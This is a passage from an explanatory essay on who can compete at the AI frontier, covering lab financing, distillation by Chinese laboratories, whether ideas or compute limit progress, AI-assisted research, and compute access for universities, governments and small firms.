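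Money of this kind is easier to borrow than many people expected. Cottier and colleagues thought in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024) that investment might become a bottleneck. Anthropic then announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, and lenders have provided almost all of the money. In the largest deal, described in Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, the investors can claim the chips. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, has promised to cover most of the remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt. Most of this protected debt pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected debt, which is also repaid last, pays 8.5%.

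In 2018 OpenAI's founders had to persuade individual donors and investors to share their belief in AGI. Anthropic's lenders need to believe only that it will pay rent for five years, and a supplier will cover much of the loss if it doesn't. But a new laboratory with the same conviction and no customers or well-known partners would struggle to borrow on such terms.

Unpublished methods are another obstacle. OpenAI described GPT-3's size, data and training in some detail, but kept all three secret for GPT-4 in 2023. Laboratories usually get such knowledge by hiring someone who has it. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Still, secrets leak quickly. OpenAI did not publish how it trained o1, the first reasoning model, but several laboratories had built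 their own reasoning models within months.

### A few months behind

Chinese laboratories remain close to the frontier despite having much less computing power. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Yet in October 2026 the best model with downloadable parameters, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was only six or seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity skills, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the new restrictions could widen the gap to as much as nine months.

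*Keeping up with the GPTs* considers three ways a laboratory could make up for having a tenth of its rivals' computing power. It could invent better methods, though richer laboratories do that too and can test more ideas. It could copy other people's methods, as happened with reasoning models, but it would still need several months to train a new model while the leaders moved on. Or it could train on answers written by a rival's model, which is known as *distillation*.

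Epoch AI thinks distillation helps most, and guesses that it reduces the compute needed several times over, though probably not tenfold. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude to distill it. A small model can learn only a limited amount this way. DeepSeek trained a range of smaller models on R1's answers, and on a hard mathematics competition where R1 scored 79.8%, the model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

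It is hard to tell how much a particular model owes to distillation. In July 2026, White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the output of Anthropic's Fable and of using banned Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) reports that several researchers replied that nobody had produced evidence of distillation, and that some pointed to K3's own technical innovations.

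These laboratories show that a company with skilled staff and perhaps a tenth of the leaders' money can build what the leaders had half a year ago. But the company can't get ahead through distillation, which requires a better model to learn from. The leaders can also make distillation harder, as OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to do, or withhold their best models.

### Are ideas scarce again?

The money claim also depends on more computing continuing to produce better models without important new ideas. Ilya Sutskever, whose remark about conviction is often used to support the popular view of GPT-3, no longer thinks it will. In his November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that scaling had given companies a low-risk way to invest, so everyone had started doing the same thing, and there were now more companies than ideas. The supply of text for pretraining is finite, and he doubted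 that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. He thought the deeper problem was that models generalise much worse than people, and nobody knows how to fix that.

Sutskever also argued that good ideas don't need the largest computers. The experiments behind the Transformer, for example, used a few dozen GPUs at most. He has an interest in this being true, because his company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion, which is a lot for pure research but far less than OpenAI's budget.

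Progress has not slowed since then. Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. This partly supports Sutskever, because reasoning models came from a new training method and not just a larger budget. But the method came from OpenAI, which had far more computing power than most of its rivals. It also gave laboratories a new way to turn computing power into better results.

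A more serious objection is that money may also buy ideas, because AI systems have begun to help with research. The evaluator METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, according to a summary by Globaia. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speedup in October 2026.

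METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3-fold or 3-fold, and its estimate fell to 1.4-fold when it included other laboratories' models. But if AI is even part of the cause, a laboratory can improve its methods by spending more on computing as well as by hiring more researchers.

So far AI mainly assists human researchers. METR found that it can't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. When Epoch AI tried Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own work, none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

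Anthropic evidently expects that to change. It warned in its share prospectus that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless AI can improve AI.

If that happens, Sutskever could be right that ideas are scarce but wrong about who will find them, because the laboratories with the most computing could run the most AI researchers. Smaller rivals would get some of the benefit by paying to use the leaders' public models, but none from any stronger models the leaders did not release.

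### Universities, governments and small firms

University researchers can do far more than they could in 2020, but they are much further from the frontier. At $2 an hour for an H100, a $1 million grant buys about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, twice GPT-3's compute and about 1/800 of Grok 4's. That is plenty for studying how models learn and inventing methods that work at small scale, but not for testing whether those methods keep their advantage in a frontier model. To find that out, a university will usually have to publish the idea and wait for a company to try it, or let its researchers leave to join one.

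A government could pay for a frontier laboratory, but not from an ordinary research budget. One gigawatt data center costs about 11,000 times as much as the public computing grant used to train BLOOM. The chips exist, and Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI computing power is used outside frontier laboratories. A government would also need people who have trained such models, and Meta's experience suggests that paying them well may not be enough. Governments have more influence over who else can compete, because they control export licences, building permits and much of the access to electricity.

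Small firms have little reason to train a large model from scratch. They can download one that is several months old and adapt it, or pay for access to a better one. Downloading depends on companies continuing to release their models, and they often change their minds. Mark Zuckerberg called open models "the path forward" in 2024, but by April 2026 Meta was reportedly planning to keep its next model closed, at least at first. Alibaba has also shown signs of releasing fewer. A small firm that builds on free models therefore relies on the strategy of a much larger company, which may be in China and short of chips.
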